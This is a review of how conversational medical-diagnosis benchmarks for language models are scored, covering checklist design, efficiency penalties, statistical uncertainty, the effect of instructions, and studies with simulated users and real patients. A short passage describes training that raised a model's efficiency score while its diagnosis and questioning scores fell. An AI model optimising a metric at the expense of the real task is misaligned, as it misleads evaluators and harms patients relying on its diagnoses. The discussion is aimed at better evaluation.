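In *MedRoundsQA*, three residents questioned the same simulated patient as the models on 60 difficult cases. The residents diagnosed 48.3% correctly on average and took 7.3 turns, while five models averaged 26.7% and 12.3 turns. One resident took 5.6 turns per case and was right 45% of the time, while HuatuoGPT took 5.3 and was right 25% of the time. A short consultation is evidently not a fault in itself, but *MedRoundsQA* doesn't report the physicians' coverage, so these results don't directly test whether physicians can diagnose correctly with low coverage.

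Medical educators have argued about this for decades. The best-known evidence is from *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), in which Hodges, Regehr and colleagues used two psychiatry stations and found that checklist scores did not reflect examinees' growing expertise.

In a follow-up study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) looked for something better to score. They filmed 14 medical students, 14 family-medicine residents and 14 family physicians as each interviewed two simulated patients, then classified every remark. Questions made up 76% of the students' remarks and 67% of the physicians'. Only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers found the other patterns too subtle to count. They still recommended giving credit for the order and organisation of questions,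 summaries, explanations and empathy.

Wood and Pugh re-examined the claim in 2019 with 27 stations taken by first- to fourth-year internal medicine residents. There was only one station where examiners' overall ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This is much broader evidence than two psychiatry stations, but fourth-year residents may not yet have learned to skip what an experienced physician skips. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) also cites a review of 45 studies that found the case for checklists stronger than earlier work had suggested. Checklists can penalise expertise, but most well-designed ones probably don't.

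Examiners could also drop the list and give one overall rating. Cunnington, Neville and Norman compared the two methods with 96 medical students at eight stations and found them equally reliable. This option is less attractive for language models because it would give a judge model more room for self-preference.

### Changing what the score rewards

Weighting is the simplest way to stop minor questions from counting as much as important ones. Homer and colleagues re-marked a final-year medical exam of 13 stations under a weighted and a simpler scheme. The overall result differed for only 3% of students, but they made up about 30% of those near the pass mark. The weighted scores were also slightly more reliable. If rubrics for language models behave similarly, weights will rarely change the order of models with very different scores but could easily change the order of models with close ones.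 Frank (2006), in *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, notes that doctors often disagree about both the items and their weights.

A more promising remedy is to keep only the items that help tell the possible diagnoses apart. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, tested this with 155 fourth-year medical students and six simulated patients. Four clinicians picked the discriminating items from each case's checklist of about 20.

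| Measure | Full list | Discriminating items |
|---|---|---|
| How well an item separates strong from weak students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency of the scores | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy of the marking (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Generalizability of the scores | 0.504 | 0.533 |

The shorter lists did better on every measure, though they barely improved generalizability, an estimate of how well scores would hold up in another exam of the same kind. All the participants were students, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts would stop losing marks.

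For the man with painful urination, a discriminating rubric would keep the questions about other partners and about discharge or sores, and drop the one about sleep. It would also drop the question about drug allergies, because his answer would not help distinguish chlamydia from syphilis. This rubric is suited to testing diagnosis but would miss the unsafe prescription described earlier.

The same principle can guide which questions a model asks, as well as how it is scored. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that identifies and asks the follow-up question that would most reduce diagnostic uncertainty. The paper reports that this substantially improved diagnostic accuracy.

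Precision and penalties for wasted turns discourage exhaustive questioning more directly. Besides F1, Zhang and colleagues calculate an efficiency score. They take their timing score, which is higher when a model finds its targets early, and reduce it for turns that found nothing:

efficiency = timing × (1 − 0.3 × share of ineffective turns)

The penalty is mild, since even a consultation in which almost every turn is wasted loses less than a third of its timing score. The efficiency score also keeps the timing score's main weakness, which is that it ignores targets the model never found. Suppose a case has eight targets, and a model finds one in each of its first three turns and gives a diagnosis on the fourth. Its efficiency would be 92.5%, higher than any of the eight systems scored, even though it missed five targets.

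Training can raise a model's efficiency score while making its diagnoses and questioning worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reward for correct diagnoses from training, efficiency on the hospital cases rose from 82.9% to 90.8%, while the diagnosis score fell from 44.6% to 36.4% and the questioning score from 57.2% to 53.2%. They give efficiency only a tenth of the total score and advise looking at it once the other two scores are acceptable.

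### Questions that rule out a rare danger

Rewarding a model only for informative questions can lead it to miss a dangerous condition that is rare. Suppose 1% of patients with some complaint have a condition that needs emergency treatment, and one question would reliably reveal it. On average, that question reduces uncertainty by only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question that decides between two equally likely ordinary diagnoses. A model that picks questions by how much uncertainty they remove would ask about the emergency last or not at all.

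The omission barely affects accuracy either. A model that never asks the question would lose at most one percentage point, and a benchmark of 200 cases would contain about two such patients. The omission does lower coverage if the question is on the rubric.

Whether the question is worth asking depends on how likely the condition is and how much harm asking could prevent. If missing the condition does 1,000 times as much harm as asking one unnecessary question, then at a probability of 1% the expected benefit of asking is ten times the harm. This is why doctors ask many questions to which they expect the answer "no".

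Kesmen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the urgency of 52% of the cases that physicians agreed needed emergency care. That figure doesn't separate warning signs the model failed to elicit from those it had but misjudged, and only the first kind of failure would lower coverage.

Researchers could score diagnostic search and safety separately. Discriminating items would measure how well a model searches for the diagnosis, with a penalty for wasted turns if needed. Warning signs, allergies and current medicines would go on a short safety list exempt from that penalty, and omissions would cap the model's score, as Jiang and colleagues recommend. *MedDialogRubrics* already has a category for urgency and triage, so Gong and colleagues could report part of this safety score from the consultations they have run.

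## How far the measured gaps can be trusted

In two of the tests described so far, a DeepSeek model nearly tied with another model in static accuracy but clearly led it in conversation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite by 11.8 points on the 1,000 journal cases that Ravenda and colleagues used. DeepSeek-v3.2 led GPT-5-mini by 9.5 points on the 200 MedQA cases in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*. Chance could have affected the second gap much more, because it was measured on far fewer cases.

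### Sampling error

If each model had seen its own random set of cases, the first gap, with 1,000 cases, would have a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of 7.5 to 16.1 points. The second gap, with 200 cases, would have a standard error of about 4.7 points and an interval of 0.2 to 18.8 points.

Both models in each pair actually saw the same cases, so McNemar's test is more suitable. If *b* is the number of cases that only the first model solved and *c* the number that only the second solved, the gap in standard errors is roughly:

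z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For the journal cases, the published totals are enough to show that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek solved 503 cases and Gemini 385, a difference of 118. Even if they had never solved the same case, *b* + *c*, the number of cases that only one model solved, would be 888, and the gap would still be about four standard errors.

DeepSeek solved 141 of the 200 MedQA cases and GPT-5-mini solved 122. That difference of 19 is statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 85 cases that one model solved and the other missed. If the models' errors were unrelated, there would be about 91 such cases. The true number is probably lower because models tend to miss the same cases, but the totals alone don't show what it is.

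Whether the gap widened has to be tested separately, because the static scores have sampling error too. The table gives the change in DeepSeek's lead from the static test to the interactive one, in percentage points. The standard errors are calculated as if all four scores came from separate samples, so they are probably somewhat too large.

| Cases | Static gap | Interactive gap | Change | Standard error of the change |
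|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases (1,000) | 0.4 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| EviMed, MedQA cases only (200) | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| EviMed, all five sources (1,000) | −4.1 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 2.8 |

The MedQA cases alone therefore don't establish that the gap between DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5-mini grew. The full set of EviMed cases does, although the two models were not tied on those cases to begin with.

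Picking the most striking pair after seeing the results also makes chance differences look meaningful. Seven models form 21 pairs and ten models form 45, and a few of those pairs will show a gap by chance. A strict correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs, which raises the required change from about two standard errors to 3.0 for 21 pairs and 3.3 for 45. The change is 3.9 standard errors on the journal cases and 3.5 across all of EviMed, so both exceed the stricter threshold.

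### Why cases are the unit

Inquiry tests give many marks per case. The 200 MedQA cases in EviMed contain about 5,500 facts, and DeepSeek-v3.2 obtained, on average, 44.3% of the facts in a case. Treating each fact as an independent observation would give that average a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

That is too small, because facts in the same case tend to be found or missed together. A model that doesn't suspect an infection in the man with painful urination will probably miss his trip, his other partners and any discharge. Turns are even less independent, since each question depends on the replies before it. If a case has *m* facts and the correlation between two facts in the same case is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of:

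1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 28 facts and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 6.4, which raises the standard error from 0.7 to 1.7 points. A new patient adds much more information than another rubric item for the same patient.

Zhang and colleagues correctly treat their test's 100 hospital cases and 70 online cases as the units of analysis, rather than its 1,451 target questions. To calculate a confidence interval, they repeatedly draw whole cases at random with replacement, keeping each case's questions and repeated runs together, and recalculate the scores. On their combined score for diagnosis, questioning and efficiency, their trained model beat GPT-5.4 by 3.8 points on the hospital cases, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.3. The interval accounts for the choice of cases but not for randomness in training. To measure that, they would need to train the model again from a different random start.

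### Running the same test again

A doctor model can word its first question differently when it is run again on the same case, and this may change the rest of the consultation. Zhang and colleagues ran every system five times on the same cases. The median standard deviation of the combined score between runs was 1.41 points.

With that much variation, two equally good systems tested once each could differ by up to 3.9 points by chance (1.96 × √2 × 1.41). Averaging five runs reduces the margin to about 1.7 points. GPT-5.4 scored 46.6 on the online cases and Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical scored 46.4, a gap too small to show which is better, even after five runs.

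Repeated runs can't replace additional cases. If *B* is the variance between cases, *W* the variance between runs of the same case, *n* the number of cases and *R* the number of runs per case, the variance of the average score is:

B/n + W/(nR)

Repeating the test reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. Suppose a model solves 60% of 200 cases. If it always solves the same 120 cases, every run gives the same score and repeating the test adds no information. If it has a 60% chance of solving each case, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and another run is as useful as 200 new cases. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and finding out where takes more than one run.

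The size of the gaps also depends on which model makes the diagnosis from the transcripts. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 for every transcript, then replaced it with two other models in turn. The same system stayed in first place, but its lead shrank to 0.44 points when GPT-5.4 read the online consultations.

### The model or its instructions

*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* shows how much the same model's score can change. On DiagnosisArena, the journal cases within EviMed, GPT-5-mini obtained 47.2% of the facts and diagnosed 23.0% of patients correctly under ordinary instructions. With REFINE, which checks a proposed diagnosis and sends the model back for missing evidence, it obtained 64.6% of the facts and diagnosed 42.0% of patients correctly.

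The experiment also included two simpler procedures. In one, ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before each question or test request. In the other, it finishes the consultation, summarises it and diagnoses from the summary alone. The table gives the share of DiagnosisArena cases each model diagnosed correctly.

| Procedure | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 23.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
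| ReAct | 29.5% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Summary before diagnosis | 39.5% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| REFINE | 42.0% | 18.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5-mini leads Qwen2.5-72B by 13.0 points under the ordinary instructions and by 23.5 with REFINE. The summary procedure alone, without the checking step, accounts for 16.5 of GPT-5-mini's 19-point improvement. ReAct helps the two stronger models and seems to hurt the weakest.

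These results make the 9.5-point gap on the MedQA cases harder to interpret. The summary procedure raised GPT-5-mini's score on those cases from 61.0% to 69.5%, one point below DeepSeek-v3.2's score under the ordinary instructions. The experiment did not include DeepSeek, which might have gained as much. The gap could reflect a stable difference between the models, or only that GPT-5-mini is worse at questioning and diagnosing within one long conversation.

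Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) show in *MeDxAgent* that instructions can reverse the order of two models. They built a benchmark of 4,421 cases from five sources and tested GPT-4o, Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, first as plain doctor models and then inside a system that summarises the conversation, collects opinions from simulated specialists, looks up diseases in a knowledge graph and lists missing evidence. As plain doctor models, GPT-4o and Grok-4.1 scored 47.1% and 51.5%, averaged over the five sources. Inside the full system, GPT-4o scored 57.4% and Grok-4.1 about 54%.

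GPT-4o probably had an advantage, because Sanghvi and colleagues developed the system on it and did not retune the prompts for the other models. On the cases from PubMed, the full system raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 5.7 points but lowered Grok-4.1's by 5.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 5.3. Any benchmark could favour one model in the same way if its designers refined the instructions by testing them on that model.

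The timing of an instruction can matter as much as its content. Sanghvi and colleagues told GPT-4o to ask questions that would distinguish between its leading diagnoses. Accuracy was 34.7% when this instruction took effect on turn 2, far below the plain version, and 52.8% when it took effect on turn 10. Their explanation is that an early list of diagnoses is mostly guesswork, so the model then asks about the wrong diseases.

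They also found that testing components one at a time can be misleading. Three of the four added components lowered accuracy by one or two points when used alone, but removing any of those three from the full system also lowered accuracy.

When a consultation ends also depends on the model. In this benchmark, it ends when the model reports 95% confidence in a diagnosis or reaches 20 turns. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed when it was made to continue to the limit (51.6% instead of 51.7%). But the specialist panel on its own tended to end consultations too soon, because agreement among the simulated specialists inflated the reported confidence. A model that generally reports high confidence could score lower under the same rule without being worse at choosing questions.

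An interactive score therefore measures a model together with its instructions, turn limit and stopping rule. Giving every model the same simple instructions fairly tests how they behave without special preparation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) comes close to this with the instruction "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient." A hospital choosing a model for a product would learn more from a comparison in which developers put equal effort into tuning the procedure for each model, using cases separate from the test cases.

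### When people do the talking

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which some later papers call HELPMed, reports the best-known experiment with human users. The randomised study recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to respond to a written scenario, such as a sudden severe headache, as if it were happening to them. Each person had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

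When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

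The loss occurred in two stages. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, and how often it mentioned one at any point while talking to a person.

| Model | Given the scenario | Talking to a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 points were lost because the model never reached a relevant condition. At least another 34 were lost because people did not include the model's suggestion in their own answer. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and people were not much better at picking out the right ones.

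Only the first stage resembles an inquiry test, and even there the participant decided what to type and nobody had instructed the model to take a history. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of these, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A doctor model that had to conduct the interview might have obtained more of the missing information. The 34.5% figure is also based on participants' final answers, so it is not comparable with the interactive accuracy of a doctor model.

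Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results, using 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's MedQA score was higher than the share of people who named a relevant condition. In several, the model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of people named one. The two measures were largely uncorrelated, though some scenarios had few matching questions, with only six about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain.

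They also replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the human results. The simulated users also didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to the human participants' success, and their success at choosing the right action was only weakly related.

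Simulated users also behaved too consistently. Bean and colleagues ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated user chose the right action either every time or never. The 300 conversations therefore gave little more information about that choice than 30 would have.

The study gives good reason to distrust absolute scores from simulated patients, but weaker reason to distrust the ranking of doctor models. It compared scenarios within each model, and three models are too few to show whether a simulation ranks models correctly. Its simulated users also had to understand advice and act on it, whereas the patient in an inquiry test only answers questions.

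*MedRoundsQA* provides some evidence that the choice of patient simulator matters little. With GPT-4o as the doctor, switching among three patient models changed accuracy by at most two points on 100 cases. But the experiment used only one doctor model, so it doesn't show whether a gap between two doctor models would persist with a different patient model.

### Consultations with actors and patients

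AMIE, Google's system for diagnostic conversations, leads the interview. Its developers first tested it with trained actors, as in an OSCE. Sanghvi and colleagues describe that first evaluation as 149 primary-care consultations in which AMIE performed at the level of physicians. Actors speak more naturally than most simulated patients, but they still follow a script with a known diagnosis.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE at a Boston clinic. One hundred adults described their problem to AMIE by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched for safety problems. The researchers compared AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with the final diagnosis in the patient's chart eight weeks later. The list contained the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who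 attended their appointment. The final diagnosis was among the first three entries for 75% and at the top for 56%.

These results show that a system can take a useful history from real patients. They are far better than the headline figure from Bean and colleagues, but the studies measured different things. Brodeur and colleagues scored the system's list of diagnoses, so the closer comparison is with the 66% to 73% of conversations in Bean and colleagues' study in which a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. AMIE also had a procedure built for the task, in which it tracks gaps in the history, revises its list and summarises the case so that the patient can correct it.

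The patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded people who were known to be pregnant, had mental health complaints or could not use a computer. Even so, real patients did things that few simulators do. Two had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss a problem that wasn't the one on their appointment record and was of a kind the study excluded.

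Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and those of the patients' own clinicians as similar in quality, but found the clinicians' management plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could draw on both the appointment and AMIE's transcript, which they received beforehand, so the two interviews were not independent. Of the 60 clinicians who returned a survey, 16 had not had a chance to read the transcript.

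The study also doesn't show whether one model questions real patients better than another. Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 encounters because of delays. With about 50 patients per model, only a difference of roughly 20 points or more in top-choice accuracy would have stood out from chance.

Other researchers try to make simulated patients more realistic by using real records. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) combines 1.3 million synthetic patients with 68,346 from a hospital's emergency records and 415 from published case reports. UserLM-8B, a model trained to write like a chatbot user, produces each patient's statements in advance. Another model selects among them during the consultation, so the patient's facts and possible replies are the same for every doctor model.

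The facts in the hospital portion are real, but the patients' wording is generated. The 1.3 million synthetic patients have only 49 diseases between them, and adding more patients with the same diseases would not show how a model handles others. Chouayfati and colleagues leave the comparison of doctor models to later work.

*TeleMedBench* (2026) draws more on real conversations, with 417 of its 996 cases coming from Chinese online consultations. Each patient script includes the clinical facts and what the patient wants from the visit. The benchmark scores clinical decisions, consultation quality and tool use separately, and a model succeeds overall only if it passes all three.

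### Results for newer models

Much of the evidence comes from old or small models. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Ravenda and colleagues tested recent models, but mostly the lighter versions, and they say that larger reasoning models still need testing. Still, GPT-6 Luna, a recent model, had the largest drop in conversation.

*KlinikeBench* includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6-astra, two of the strongest models in any of these tests. Their scores were never more than eight points apart under the benchmark's various step limits. If that experiment used only 50 tasks, the standard error of each gap is over nine points, so the results cannot show which model is better. The benchmark compares static and interactive diagnosis only for GPT-5.4 and other earlier models, so it remains unclear whether either of the two newer models loses accuracy when it has to ask for information.

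Luo and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the same simulated patients. With a cooperative patient, Gemini led GPT-5.4 by 8.2 points, but the standard error of that lead is about five points on 85 cases. Gemini also ran with extended reasoning, which it requires, while the other models ran without it. Luo and colleagues had dropped 22 of their original 107 cases because none of the tested models could solve them, so all the scores are higher than they would be on the full set.

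In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, physicians and Gemini, Claude Opus, GPT and Kimi models questioned the same kind of simulated patient, on 150 synthetic Polish cases. Each model went through the cases once, with a limit of 30 exchanges per consultation. GPT reached the limit in two consultations, which counted as failures. With one run of 150 cases, two models scoring around 60% would need to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance, though a paired test could reduce that margin.

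### What a convincing comparison would report

Most of what is missing from these studies would be fairly cheap to add. A convincing comparison of two doctor models would report:

- Each model's accuracy on the same cases with the full record and in conversation, with a confidence interval for the change in the gap. If accuracy were about 75% with the record and 50% in conversation, an unpaired test would need about 690 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change, and about 2,700 for a 5-point one.
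- The number of cases that only one of the models solved, so that readers can run a paired test.
- Several runs per case, with intervals that resample whole cases.
- Results under one simple set of instructions and under a procedure tuned separately for each model, along with the reasoning settings, turn limit and stopping rule.
- Coverage and the number of turns, plus each model's diagnoses from the other's transcripts, to show whether the questions caused the gap.
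- Results with a second simulated patient, and the judge's error rates for each doctor model.
- A separate score for cases published after the models' training. The journal cases that Ravenda and colleagues used go back to 1992, and a model that remembers some of them could have an inflated static score.
- A trial in which real patients are randomly assigned to one of the models and the model leads the interview.

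Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to different models but let them lead the conversation, while Brodeur and colleagues had the system lead but did not randomise patients between models. A trial that combined random assignment with system-led conversation would be expensive. Detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy would take about 390 patients per model if both models' accuracy were near 50%.
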